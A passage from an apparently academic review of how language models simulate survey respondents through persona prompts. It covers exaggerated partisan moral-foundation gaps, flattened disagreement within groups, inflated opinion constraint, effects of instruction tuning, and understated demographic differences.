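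Some subgroups don't fit the general pattern. Young reports that conservative women cared about harm roughly as much as liberal women did, and that the difference between conservatives and liberals came from the men. A model that lowers the harm score whenever it plays a conservative woman would therefore produce a false difference. Among Black Americans, conservatism was only very weakly linked to authority and purity. Outside the United States, Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, found effects that were similar in size overall but weaker in traditionalist and group-oriented cultures.

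### People asked to play a typical partisan

Graham and colleagues also had participants fill in the questionnaire as "a typical liberal" or "a typical conservative" would. This task resembles a persona prompt, and the answers showed the kernel-of-truth pattern. Participants got the direction of the difference right on all five foundations, but the groups they imagined were 2.1 times as far apart as the real ones on harm and fairness, 2.9 times on loyalty, 1.9 times on authority and 1.6 times on purity. On average, the imagined liberals and conservatives were even further apart than people who placed themselves at the two extremes of the political scale.

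Loyalty seems to be exaggerated most, but mostly because its real gap is so small. People added between 0.57 and 0.73 scale points to the gap on every foundation. An error of similar size gives a higher ratio when the real gap is smaller, so ranking foundations by ratio partly reflects how much the groups really differ.

Liberals exaggerated the most. They imagined a gap between the two groups on harm that was 2.7 times the real one, compared with 1.2 times for conservatives, mainly because they greatly underestimated how much conservatives care about suffering. Both sides exaggerated their own group as well as the other.

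### GPT-3 as a conservative

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) introduced the word "caricature" to this part of the literature in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. They gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, first with no persona and then with prompts such as "You are politically conservative." They then added up the absolute differences between its scores on the five foundations and those from an earlier survey of 1,613 anonymous internet users.

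When prompted to answer as a conservative, GPT-3 gave much less weight to fairness than real conservatives do. The prompt raised the model's total error relative to conservatives from 1.23 points, without a persona, to 2.44. It also raised the error for conservative Americans in a second sample (2.57 to 2.90) and for conservative Korean students (2.57 to 2.97). The liberal prompt, by contrast, reduced the error for liberal internet users from 4.03 to 2.53. Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 had absorbed "a sort of caricature of political conservatism" from its training data.

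The comparison with the default is weaker evidence than it seems. Conservatives give all five foundations similar weight, so anyone else who does will resemble them. Someone who answered 3 to every item would differ from the conservatives in the table above by a total of 1.0 points and from the liberals by 3.9. DaVinci2's default answers were about as far from the two groups in the earlier survey, so the default may have matched conservatives simply because it had no strong priorities. The evidence against the persona is its own error of about half a point per foundation.

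A second experiment provides some independent evidence of caricature. The researchers had the model respond to a charity worker raising money for Save the Children. The conservative persona gave $24 on average and usually refused outright, while the liberal persona gave $96 and the model without a persona gave $93. Abdulhai and colleagues note that in human studies, American conservatives give more than liberals. A persona described only as willing to sacrifice itself for its country gave $145, so the conservative persona's low figure didn't come from valuing loyalty, and the model seems to have associated the word "conservative" with stinginess.

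These results all come from one version of GPT-3. The other versions and Google's PaLM did not adapt to political prompts in the same way.

### Twelve open models, and a different error

*Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025) tested twelve open models with 7 to 176 billion parameters. Each model answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire fifty times with no persona and fifty times each as someone "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate and conservative. Averaged over three human samples, the liberal personas differed from real liberals by 0.67 points per foundation, and the conservative personas differed from real conservatives by 0.97 points. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

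In at least eight of the twelve models, the moderate persona was closer to conservative internet users than the conservative persona was. In four of them, even the liberal persona was closer. The distances suggest that the conservative personas had not overshot, although the pattern resembles GPT-3's problem.

If a persona overshoots real conservatives on every foundation, always in the direction away from liberals, it is farther from liberals than from conservatives by the full distance between the two human groups. Among the internet users, that distance is at least 0.83 points per foundation, because the liberal personas of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B were 0.83 points closer to liberals than to conservatives, and a persona's distances from two groups can't differ by more than the groups differ from each other. GPT-3's conservative persona was 0.72 points farther from liberals than from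 conservatives, which is fairly close to the difference that overshooting on every foundation would produce.

For the twelve conservative personas, the difference is only 0.25 to 0.68. In five models it is the same to three decimals, 0.254. These five most likely scored above both human groups on all five foundations, which would make the difference depend only on the human averages and so be identical across them. If so, they portrayed conservatives as people who found everything morally important, including harm and fairness, rather than as hard-hearted. The prompt may have contributed to the high scores, because it described a scale from 0 to 5 but told the model to reply with a number from 1 to 5.

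Münker interprets the poorer match for conservatives as a left-leaning bias, but it could also arise without any political lean if the personas agree too readily with every moral statement. Telling these explanations apart would require separate scores for each moral foundation, but the published distances combine all five.

### Six models place the parties

Jeoung and colleagues provide the most detailed numbers. They tested six models on ten ANES questions and the MFQ, running each item 20 times. Both sets of prompts asked about the party rather than a voter, while the human answers came from partisans describing their own views. The human MFQ answers came from 919 people in an earlier research project, including 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats.

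The table gives the mean γ, which is the error as a share of the real gap between the parties. The standard deviations in brackets show how much γ varied across ANES topics or moral foundations.

| | ANES | MFQ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 (0.86) | 0.27 (0.50) |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 (1.03) | 0.45 (0.67) |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 (0.71) | 0.60 (1.13) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 (1.74) | 0.02 (0.54) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 (1.75) | 0.90 (0.51) |
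| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 (2.19) | −0.33 (2.18) |
| People placing the parties | 0.44 (1.16) | – |

Every model has a higher average on ANES than the human guessers, but the spread is so large that only the first three averages are clearly above zero. On the MFQ, where each average covers just five foundations, only Qwen's is clearly above zero. The ANES figures for Qwen and Llama 3 need extra caution because another table in the paper gives nearly the same means and standard deviations for these two models under a different index, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.

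Part of the spread comes from topics on which the parties' voters hardly differ. On women's rights, real Republicans and Democrats were 0.27 points apart on a seven-point scale, but Llama 2 placed the parties 3 points apart, 11 times the real gap. On the median topic, people placed the parties 1.4 times as far apart as the voters were, Llama 2 placed them 2.0 times as far apart, and GPT-3.5 3.2 times. On health insurance, for instance, Democrats averaged 3.1 and Republicans 4.9. People guessed 2.9 and 5.1, while GPT-3.5 answered 2.3 and 6.9. Both people and models were placing parties here, so the difference between a party and its voters can't explain the models' extra exaggeration.

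### Foundation by foundation

On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Jeoung and colleagues conclude that models noticeably exaggerated Republicans' positions on loyalty and authority but exaggerated them very little on harm and purity, with Llama 3 8B as an exception. However, their measure of exaggeration, γ, covers only Republicans, and the gap between the parties also depends on the models' error for Democrats.

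For four of the models, the published figures are detailed enough to calculate the whole gap between the parties. The models' Republican means and γ values imply that human Republicans and Democrats differ by about 0.35 points on harm, 0.45 on fairness, 0.5 on loyalty, 0.65 on authority and 0.85 on purity, on a scale from 1 to 6. The approximate ratios below are each model's gap divided by the human gap. The numbers in brackets are γ for Republicans, and a positive value always means that the model pushed them away from Democrats. The last row gives the same figures for the people who imagined typical liberals and conservatives in 2012.

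| | Harm | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.7 (−0.55) | 2.7 (0.18) | 2.0 (0.86) | 1.8 (−0.13) | 1.1 (−0.27) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 (0.06) | 2.0 (1.13) | 1.6 (0.22) | 2.3 (0.09) | 1.4 (−0.16) |
| GPT-4 | 2.5 (−0.44) | 2.9 (−0.49) | 1.8 (2.14) | 2.5 (1.25) | 1.4 (0.48) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 (−0.04) | 3.8 (1.13) | 2.6 (1.05) | 3.1 (0.49) | 1.3 (−0.40) |
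| People guessing | 2.1 (1.10) | 2.1 (0.96) | 2.9 (1.76) | 1.9 (0.63) | 1.6 (0.50) |

Fairness has the highest ratio, or ties for it, in three of the four models, but which party is misrepresented varies by model. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro placed Republicans about half a point too low on fairness, as GPT-3 had done with its conservative persona. GPT-4 placed Republicans slightly too high and Democrats higher still. Several models therefore exaggerate the fairness gap, but only some portray conservatives as caring little about fairness. The five open models probably do not, since they seem to have rated everything highly.

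On harm, people underrated conservatives' compassion, but none of the four models did so to any real extent, and two overrated it. Llama 2, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro instead exaggerated the party gap by overrating Democrats, whom they placed at 5.4 to 5.5 when the real average was about 4.7. GPT-3.5 understated the gap. The ratios for harm are also the least certain, because the human gap is smallest there. If the answers varied as much as those in the 2012 sample, the human gap has a margin of error of about ±0.14, and Llama 2's ratio of 2.7 could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.5.

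Loyalty is the only foundation on which all four models moved Republicans away from Democrats, and GPT-4 did so by a full point. But GPT-4 also placed Democrats about 0.7 points too high, so the gap between the parties grew by much less than a point. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, placed Republicans too low. The claim that models exaggerate loyalty most is therefore true of how they portray Republicans, but not of the gap between the parties.

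The gap between the parties on authority was at least 1.8 times too large in every model. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 got Republicans about right, and nearly all of their error came from understating how much Democrats care about authority. A second index in the study relates each party's error to how distinctive its typical answers are. Averaged over the MFQ, this index was higher for Democrats than for Republicans in five of the six models, although its standard deviations are very large.

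Purity had the lowest ratio in three of the four models, and in people too. Llama 2 came close to the real gap on purity. The upper limit of the scale can't explain this, since Republicans average only about 4.1 out of 6, so the models had plenty of room to overshoot. A fixed error added to each gap would produce a low ratio on purity, as it did for people. But the models' errors on purity were also smaller in scale points, about 0.3 on average compared with more than 0.8 on fairness and authority.

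### How much rests on one dataset

The ratios for the four models share a single human baseline of 716 partisans, so a quirk in that sample would affect every row. They also share the third-person prompt. A model might exaggerate more when describing "the Republicans" than when answering as one, and none of these studies compared the two on the MFQ. For the harm and fairness items, the researchers also reversed the models' answer scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement, whereas people had used the normal scale. The very high harm scores for Democrats suggest that most of the models followed the reversal. GPT-3.5, whose harm result is puzzling, may sometimes have answered on the normal scale.

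Only the exaggerated fairness gap is supported by a study with a different model, prompt and human sample, and there only by GPT-3's conservative persona. Models and human guessers both show the purity pattern, but the evidence for models comes entirely from Jeoung and colleagues' data. Münker tests newer models and actual personas but doesn't show which moral foundations they got wrong.

Most research on more recent models addresses related questions instead. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models, among them GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing without a persona. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models were harsher on violations of care and fairness and more lenient on violations of loyalty, authority and purity. They differed most from people on loyalty,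 and among each company's models, the more capable ones were further from the human average. These default answers don't measure exaggeration, but they do mean that a newer model would have to shift a long way on loyalty to portray a Republican accurately, so a large shift there would not in itself be a caricature. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reverses the question by giving models a moral outlook and examining their political position.

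## Do models erase the disagreement inside each group?

Models mostly erase the disagreement inside each group. In recent tests, simulated people with the same profile agree with one another far more than real people with the same profile do. This loss is easy to miss because exaggerated differences between profiles, or randomness, can bring the standard deviation of a model's answers close to the human one.

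### Three kinds of spread

Studies of "diversity" in simulated answers measure three different things: how much members of a group differ from one another, how much one simulated person's answers vary when the same question is repeated, and how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another, such as a conservative's views on taxes and veterans' care.

Suppose five real conservatives and five simulated ones answer an item on a seven-point scale, and answer it again ten days later.

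| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, first round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Real, second round | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Simulated, first round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Simulated, second round | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The real and simulated groups both have a mean of 5 and an SD of 1.4 in both rounds, so the spread ratio is 1. But the real answers correlate at 0.8 between rounds and the simulated ones at 0, as would be expected if the model assigned the five numbers at random each time. Researchers can detect this difference only by asking each question more than once.

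Random answers also weaken the correlations between issues. If two items are equally reliable,

observed correlation = correlation between settled opinions × reliability.

If the settled opinions of a model's personas correlate at 0.6 and its answers have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.3. If the human correlation is also 0.3, the model appears accurate only because noise in its answers offsets an overly strong correlation between its personas' opinions.

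Bang and colleagues wrote a sampler that uses no language model and draws each answer from the real distribution for the person's party. It reproduces each party's mean and standard deviation, but its answers on different issues are only 0.49 times as correlated as people's.

People whose opinions are only loosely constrained, mixing liberal and conservative views, can still hold each opinion firmly rather than answer at random. Bang and colleagues follow the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 account, in which most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged are consistently liberal or conservative. Yet in Bang and colleagues' survey data, weak partisans repeated their earlier answers about as reliably as strong partisans did.

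Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared how much answers vary between people with how much one person's answers vary, on a topic far from politics. Earlier researchers had asked people twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. A person's two choices were generally closer to each other than to other people's choices, as expected if individuals have their own associations. Ten small open models, with 7 billion parameters each, did the same task, each simulating 150 people. In every model, the simulated people were harder to tell apart by their answers than the real people were.

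### A thousand runs with one answer

The most extreme loss of disagreement on record comes from an old model, text-davinci-003 (a GPT-3.5 model). In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 psychology studies on it, about a thousand times each. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, which made the planned analysis impossible. All 1,040 runs preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50, a choice on which real participants had split about evenly. All 1,030 judged it wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, while 17% of real participants thought it permissible. When the researchers added random demographic details to the trolley prompt, all 982 runs still judged it wrong.

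Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, but some of the answers depended only on the order of the options. When asked about its politics, the model chose "strongly conservative", the last option on the list, in 99.6% of runs. With the options reversed, it chose "strongly liberal", which was now last, in 99.3%.

In the same runs, the model then rated the five moral foundations. The ratings from the "liberal" runs were closer to those of human conservatives than to those of human liberals, with a total distance over the five foundations of 2.9 points from conservatives and 3.3 from liberals. These runs nearly matched real liberals on harm, fairness and loyalty, and rated harm and fairness at least as highly as liberals do. On authority they averaged 3.4, compared with 1.9 for liberals and 2.8 for conservatives. On purity they averaged 2.9, compared with 1.4 for liberals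 and 2.9 for conservatives. This is weak evidence about how the model would have played a liberal, since nobody had asked it to play one and the label came from the order of a list.

The thousand "liberal" runs all used the same prompt, so the variation among them comes from repeated answers, not from differences between individuals. On loyalty and purity, they still varied about as much as 21,933 real liberals did. The SD was 0.88 against 0.94 for real liberals on loyalty, and 1.08 against 0.94 on purity. On fairness, it was only 0.26 against 0.67.

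### Sixteen identities in free text

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, used written answers to test whether models flatten the differences within groups. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age and disability. Participants and four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) answered open questions from a set of nine. One was what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today. Others were about political issues such as immigration, or whether a given message was offensive. The researchers collected 100 answers from each source for each identity and question.

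The researchers compared the diversity of human and generated answers on three to six of the questions per identity, using four measures. The first is the share of an answer's words and word pairs that occur in fewer than 5% of the other 99 answers. The second is the average distance between the embeddings of two answers, and the third is the total variance of the embeddings. For the fourth, they sorted each answer into one of five options, such as degrees of ideology, and counted how many options the 100 answers covered.

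All four models gave less varied answers than people on every question and on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five options. The unusual-wording measure is the easiest to inflate. GPT-4 reached the human level on it only at a randomness setting so high that the text became gibberish, and even then it fell short on the other three measures.

The count of options has a weakness too, because GPT-3.5 placed the generated answers on the five-point scale, while participants placed their own. If GPT-3.5 avoided the ends of the scale, the models' answers would seem less varied than they were. But the models' answers were also less varied than the participants' on the two embedding measures, which don't depend on that sorting.

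The experiment does not show how a model would do with more information about each person. The prompt was "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America", so the model was given the same description for all 100 simulated Black women, while the 100 real women differed in age, religion, income and politics. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly described the hardship of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant explained that they use both "he" and "they". Prompts that gave each simulated person a different background might have recovered some of that variety.

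### When every simulated person has a profile

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) provides the best test of whether models erase the disagreement inside each group. The researchers took 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built a persona from each respondent's recorded attributes, including personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as these people. The researchers used the same attributes to predict both the human and the simulated answers, to see how much of the variance in each a profile accounts for.

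The table sets the human variance at 1. The first row comes from Suchecki and Florès, who also report that profiles account for 70% of Gemini's own variance and 73% of GPT-5-mini's. The other rows are calculated from those figures and are approximate, because the figures are averages over 15 questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the profile accounts for | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
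| Variance left over | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Spread ratio | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Gemini's simulated Europeans differ from one another almost as much as real Europeans do, with a spread ratio of 0.94, but only because two errors nearly cancel. Their profiles matter about three times as much as real people's do, and the disagreement that profiles can't predict is only a third as large as it is among real people.

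Noise in people's answers can't explain much of the difference. Even if half of the human variance were noise, profiles would account for only 38% of the rest, far below 70%.

Repeated runs don't restore the missing disagreement either. Variation between them equalled only 12% of the variance in people's answers that their profiles don't explain. GPT-4o's answers also seem to vary little between runs. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested 100 combinations of persona and opinion question, 50 times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 of the combinations.

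Other models are less consistent than people. In the open models that Bang and colleagues tested, two answers sampled for the same persona agreed less often than two answers from the same real person. So some of the spread they measured within parties for Qwen, which was close to the human level, is probably noise.

Any method that predicts individuals from a few facts drifts toward the average, since that is the safest guess about a stranger, so part of the flattening is not specific to language models. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared several language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that predicts a person's answers by averaging many decision trees. The random forest kept 72% of the human variance, and the language models kept 67% to 85%. Partisan items kept nearly all their variance, presumably because party predicts those answers well,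 and questions of personal judgement lost the most. Drifting toward the average is sensible when the goal is to guess each respondent's answer, but it is a fault in a simulated public, whose members are supposed to disagree.

### How tightly opinions hang together

A simulated group can match the real group's spread of answers on every question and still misrepresent which views people hold together. If half of all conservatives favour a higher minimum wage and half favour gun control, a simulation could match both figures but get the share who favour both wrong.

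Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared the personas of 28 models with real respondents on 52 attitude items from the 2024 GSS. Their main measure of constraint is the share of variance that the first principal component explains. This component is the weighted combination of all the items that captures as much of the differences between people as any single score can. In American opinion data it usually resembles a left–right scale. If all *k* items correlate equally, at *r*, its share is

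(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

With 52 unrelated items, the share is 1/52, or about 2%. It rises to 12% if every pair of items has a correlation of 0.1, and to 31% if the correlation is 0.3. At a correlation of 1, any one of a person's answers would be enough to work out the rest. Barrie and Cerina also used a measure based on the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when the items are all uncorrelated and 0 when at least one item can be calculated exactly from the others. The models' personas had substantially higher constraint than the GSS respondents.

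They then controlled for the traits in the persona descriptions, which means asking how closely opinions hang together among people who share those traits. Constraint fell in both groups, but far more among the models' personas. An invented case shows why. Say a single trait accounts for a share *s* of the variance in every item, always in the same political direction. The correlation that remains among people with the same trait is

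(r − s) / (1 − s).

Suppose real people's answers to different items have a correlation of 0.2, and the trait accounts for 5% of the variance in each item. Controlling for the trait lowers the correlation only from 0.2 to 0.16 and the first component's share of the variance from 22% to 17%. If the model's answers have a correlation of 0.5 and the trait accounts for 40% of the variance, the same control lowers the correlation to 0.17 and the share from 51% to 18%. In this example, most of the connection between the simulated opinions comes from the persona description. Real opinions are also connected for reasons that no survey profile records, such as a job, a church or a long-running argument with a brother.

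When Barrie and Cerina placed the simulated answers on the axes they had found in the GSS, the first axis was too prominent and much of the structure on the other axes was missing. Two people in the middle of the left–right scale can differ greatly on a second axis, but a model that misses that axis will give them similar answers.

The excess also appears in European data, so it is not peculiar to American parties. Suchecki and Florès calculated the effective number of independent dimensions in the answers to their 15 questions. This number would be 15 if no two questions were related and 1 if a single scale determined every answer. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

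The models also exaggerate correlations more between answers on different issues than between answers on the same issue. In the two American surveys where Bang and colleagues could compare them, the models' correlations were 1.2 to 2.4 times the human ones for items on the same issue and 1.7 to 4.7 times for items on different issues. People see much less connection between climate policy and veterans' health care than between two questions about climate policy.

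### Does instruction tuning narrow the spread?

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it on examples of good responses to instructions (supervised tuning) and usually go on to reward the responses that people or automatic checks prefer. These steps are called post-training, and they are the main suspected cause of the loss of spread.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* tested one model, Llama 3.1 70B, at the published stages of the Tulu 3 post-training recipe. At each stage, the model answered six World Values Survey questions as respondents from twelve countries. The spread ratios below compare people within the same country.

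| Stage | Correct answers | Spread ratio | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised tuning halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also created a difference between Western and other countries that the base model did not have. The later stages changed little. Off-the-shelf commercial models had ratios from 0.58 (GPT-4o) to 0.87 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), with Claude Opus 4 at 0.60. GPT-4o's answers showed no spread on whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. Kenyan respondents averaged 3.4 on that question's ten-point scale, with an SD of nearly 3.

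Most of the base model's spread ratio of 1.22 must reflect error rather than real disagreement. Every model in this test gave only its single most probable answer to each profile, and a perfectly informed model that did so would have a ratio of about 0.31. The base model's answers were indeed further from the real ones on average than those of the tuned versions. By the same standard, 0.6 is too high, which fits the finding that profiles carry too much weight. A version with further training on survey answers was the most accurate, but its ratio in Nigeria was 0.11. That is well below 0.31, so its answers left out differences that could have been predicted from the profiles.

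Jang and colleagues tested whether models can answer at random in given proportions, such as option A 70% of the time. They measured how far 200 answers departed from the target, on an index from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Instruction tuning raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 in a Llama model, from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model and from 0.20 to 0.54 in a Qwen model. Training the Qwen base model further on computer code instead of instructions did not increase its error. When they added the weight changes from instruction tuning to the base model a quarter at a time, the error grew as they added more. This is unusually direct evidence that tuning causes the rigidity, at least in models of this size (these three have 7 or 8 billion parameters).

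The studies disagree about which training stage causes the loss. In OLMo-2, another openly documented model, Jang and colleagues found that the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.44, whereas in Tulu 3 nearly all the loss came at the first stage. Murthy and colleagues found that models trained on preferences were generally less diverse than versions with only the earlier tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from three post-training lines of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and found that the same training method affected diversity differently depending on the data used before it, which may explain the mixed results.

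Safety training is not a sufficient explanation either. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* reports a test that removed it from two models. The share of human variance rose from 85% to 90% in gpt-oss but fell from 67% to 45% in Gemma 3.

Wang and colleagues blame an earlier step, the basic training objective, because it rewards a model for producing likely text. But as Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *SimBench*, a model does best on that objective by giving each possible continuation its true probability, including rare ones. They contrast this with preference training, which rewards settling on one good answer. The evidence from base models mostly supports *SimBench*, although Jang and colleagues' base models were also poor at sampling when there were five options.

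Tuning can improve a model's predictions of how a group's answers are distributed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on this task, using a score where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that all options are equally popular. On questions where people largely agree, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions tuning made predictions worse. A further analysis split the average effect into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points from narrower predictions. The comparison isn't quite even, since the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages.

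A tuned model may represent disagreement more accurately when asked for percentages than when asked to answer as individual personas. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the public's answers to 100 opinion questions, its error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when they pooled the answers of 100 personas.

### A correct difference can look extreme

Flattening inflates the standardised difference *d* even when the group means are right, and makes the difference look more certain. Suppose real conservatives average 0.5 points higher than real liberals on an item, with an SD of 1.5 within each group, and a model reproduces that gap but has an SD of 0.3 within each group. Then *d* is 0.33 for people and 1.67 for the model. If answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen conservative scores higher than a randomly chosen liberal in 59% of human pairs and 88% of simulated ones. With 100 respondents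 per group, the usual test statistic rises from 2.4, just past the conventional threshold for significance, to 11.8.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that low variance undermines standardised effects and significance tests for this reason. Park and colleagues' study has an extreme example. People tend to judge an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. The effect has a *d* of about 0.8 in people, but it was 9.25 in the GPT-3.5 runs. If the model's average ratings had been as far apart as people's, its SD would have been about a twelfth of theirs.

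The problem persists in current models. The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants of five experiments. With the richest descriptions, based on a survey and an interview, the simulated effects correlated above 0.9 with the real ones, but the median *d* was 4.9 times too large, compared with 8.2 times for demographic descriptions alone. These ratios alone don't show how much of the excess comes from exaggeration and how much from flattening.

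Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by dividing both gaps by the human SD. In the example with liberals and conservatives, the model's *d* then falls from 1.67 to 0.33, the same as for people, and the spread ratio of 0.2 shows the missing disagreement.

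## When do persona prompts understate a group difference or get its direction wrong?

Persona prompts understate group differences mainly when the profile leaves out party and ideology. In the most detailed test of such profiles, models missed 55% of the differences that two surveys found and put some groups in the wrong order. Models can also understate party gaps. Falcon-40B roughly halved one, and Llama 3 8B on average placed Republicans too close to Democrats on moral values.

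### Profiles that leave out politics

The 55% comes from *Necessary for What?*, which used 1,000 respondents to a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 respondents to a 2023 survey on national identity. Each prompt listed 15 facts about a person, such as age, race, income and religion, and eight of that person's answers to other questions. The researchers selected about 2,500 cases in which two groups of real respondents differed by at least 5 percentage points, then checked whether the answers of eleven open models showed the same differences.

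About one in nine of the differences the models produced pointed the wrong way. Roman Catholics, for instance, were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the models made atheists the more likely group to say so. Models also understated differences. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White ones to give reducing inequality a low priority, but seven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

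The prompts contained enough information for the language models to do better. A simple statistical model, given the same facts and fitted to other respondents' answers to the same question, reproduced about 80% of the differences and reversed none. The median language model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. The table covers the attitude questions in the Pew survey and pools all eleven language models.

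| Groups defined by | Real differences | Reproduced | Nearly absent | Reversed | Reproduced by the statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 58 | 46% | 37% | 2% | 86% |
| Income | 90 | 42% | 32% | 9% | 83% |
| Education | 120 | 28% | 36% | 9% | 75% |
| Marital status | 115 | 27% | 45% | 5% | 80% |
| Age | 92 | 23% | 39% | 13% | 82% |
| Religious attendance | 96 | 20% | 47% | 6% | 80% |
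| Religious affiliation | 145 | 18% | 47% | 9% | 77% |

The remaining cases were too uncertain to classify. "Reproduced" means only that the simulated gap was at least 5 points and in the right direction, so it includes gaps that were too large. The models reproduced racial gaps best here, but in the survey on national identity, differences by ethnic origin almost vanished, and nearly half of those the models did produce were reversed. Gender is missing from the table because the survey contained too few gender gaps of this size.

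Small models account for part of the understatement. On the Pew questions, the median gap ratio was 0.01 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.64 for GPT-6.1 Terra and 0.85 for Gemma 4 31B. Even the best models reproduced only about 60% of the differences. Selecting cases with a 5-point threshold also lowers the ratios somewhat, because some human gaps passed it by chance and even a perfect model would not match them. More importantly, the test left out groups that really agree, so it could not detect invented differences.

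### When agreement with the survey barely changes

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* found that personas hardly changed how well models' answers matched those of survey respondents on most questions, but changed it a lot on a few. It compared Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B with Americans in the World Values Survey on 31 questions, using more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. The personas specified eight attributes, but not politics. Adding them changed the share of exactly correct answers from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen. Random guessing would get 27.3% right.

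But a model's answers can change a lot without changing their agreement with the survey. Suppose a real person answers 3, while the model answers 4 by default and 2 with the persona. Both answers are one point off, so the agreement score is the same even though the persona overshot. Because the study measured agreement rather than the distance between groups, it can't show whether the gaps were too small or too large.

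In its breakdown by group, Llama without a persona matched 38.4% of the answers given by people with higher education and 32.9% of those given by people with the least education. With personas, it matched 37.5% and 36.2%. Qwen's gap between the two groups also narrowed, from 7.6 points to 5.2. The least educated group had only 45 members, but both models also matched the answers of about 500 people with low incomes better with personas. The personas seem to have helped a little where the default answers fitted worst. The largest changes, in both directions, tended to occur in very small groups, where chance plays a big part.

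A persona can also fail to change a model's answers. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), models wrote claims from the viewpoint of different demographic groups. For every group, they wrote claims supporting a government's right to keep public areas under video surveillance. They produced varied claims for only 15% of the political questions, but for 60% of those on gender and all of those on religion. In another example, a man with a mid-level education had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, but the model answering as him strongly disagreed. If a model gives the socially approved answer for everyone, its answers will show no difference between men and women.

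### Six German parties

Stating a persona's ideology does not guarantee a large gap between groups. In *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the 2021 German election. Each persona had an age, gender, education, income and employment status, lived in East or West Germany, and held one of five political positions from strongly left to strongly right.

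The researchers did not count the votes that the models named. They trained a classifier on the policy statements of six parties and used it to find the internal weights most closely tied to each party. Then they measured how strongly each persona activated these weights, and turned the results into a share for each party. To describe how evenly a group's support was spread, they used

normalised entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(6),

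where *p* is a party's share. The index is 1 if all six parties have equal shares and 0 if one party has everything. For example, shares running from 25% down to 10% can give about 0.97, while 60% for one party, 20% for another and 5% for each of the rest gives 0.69.

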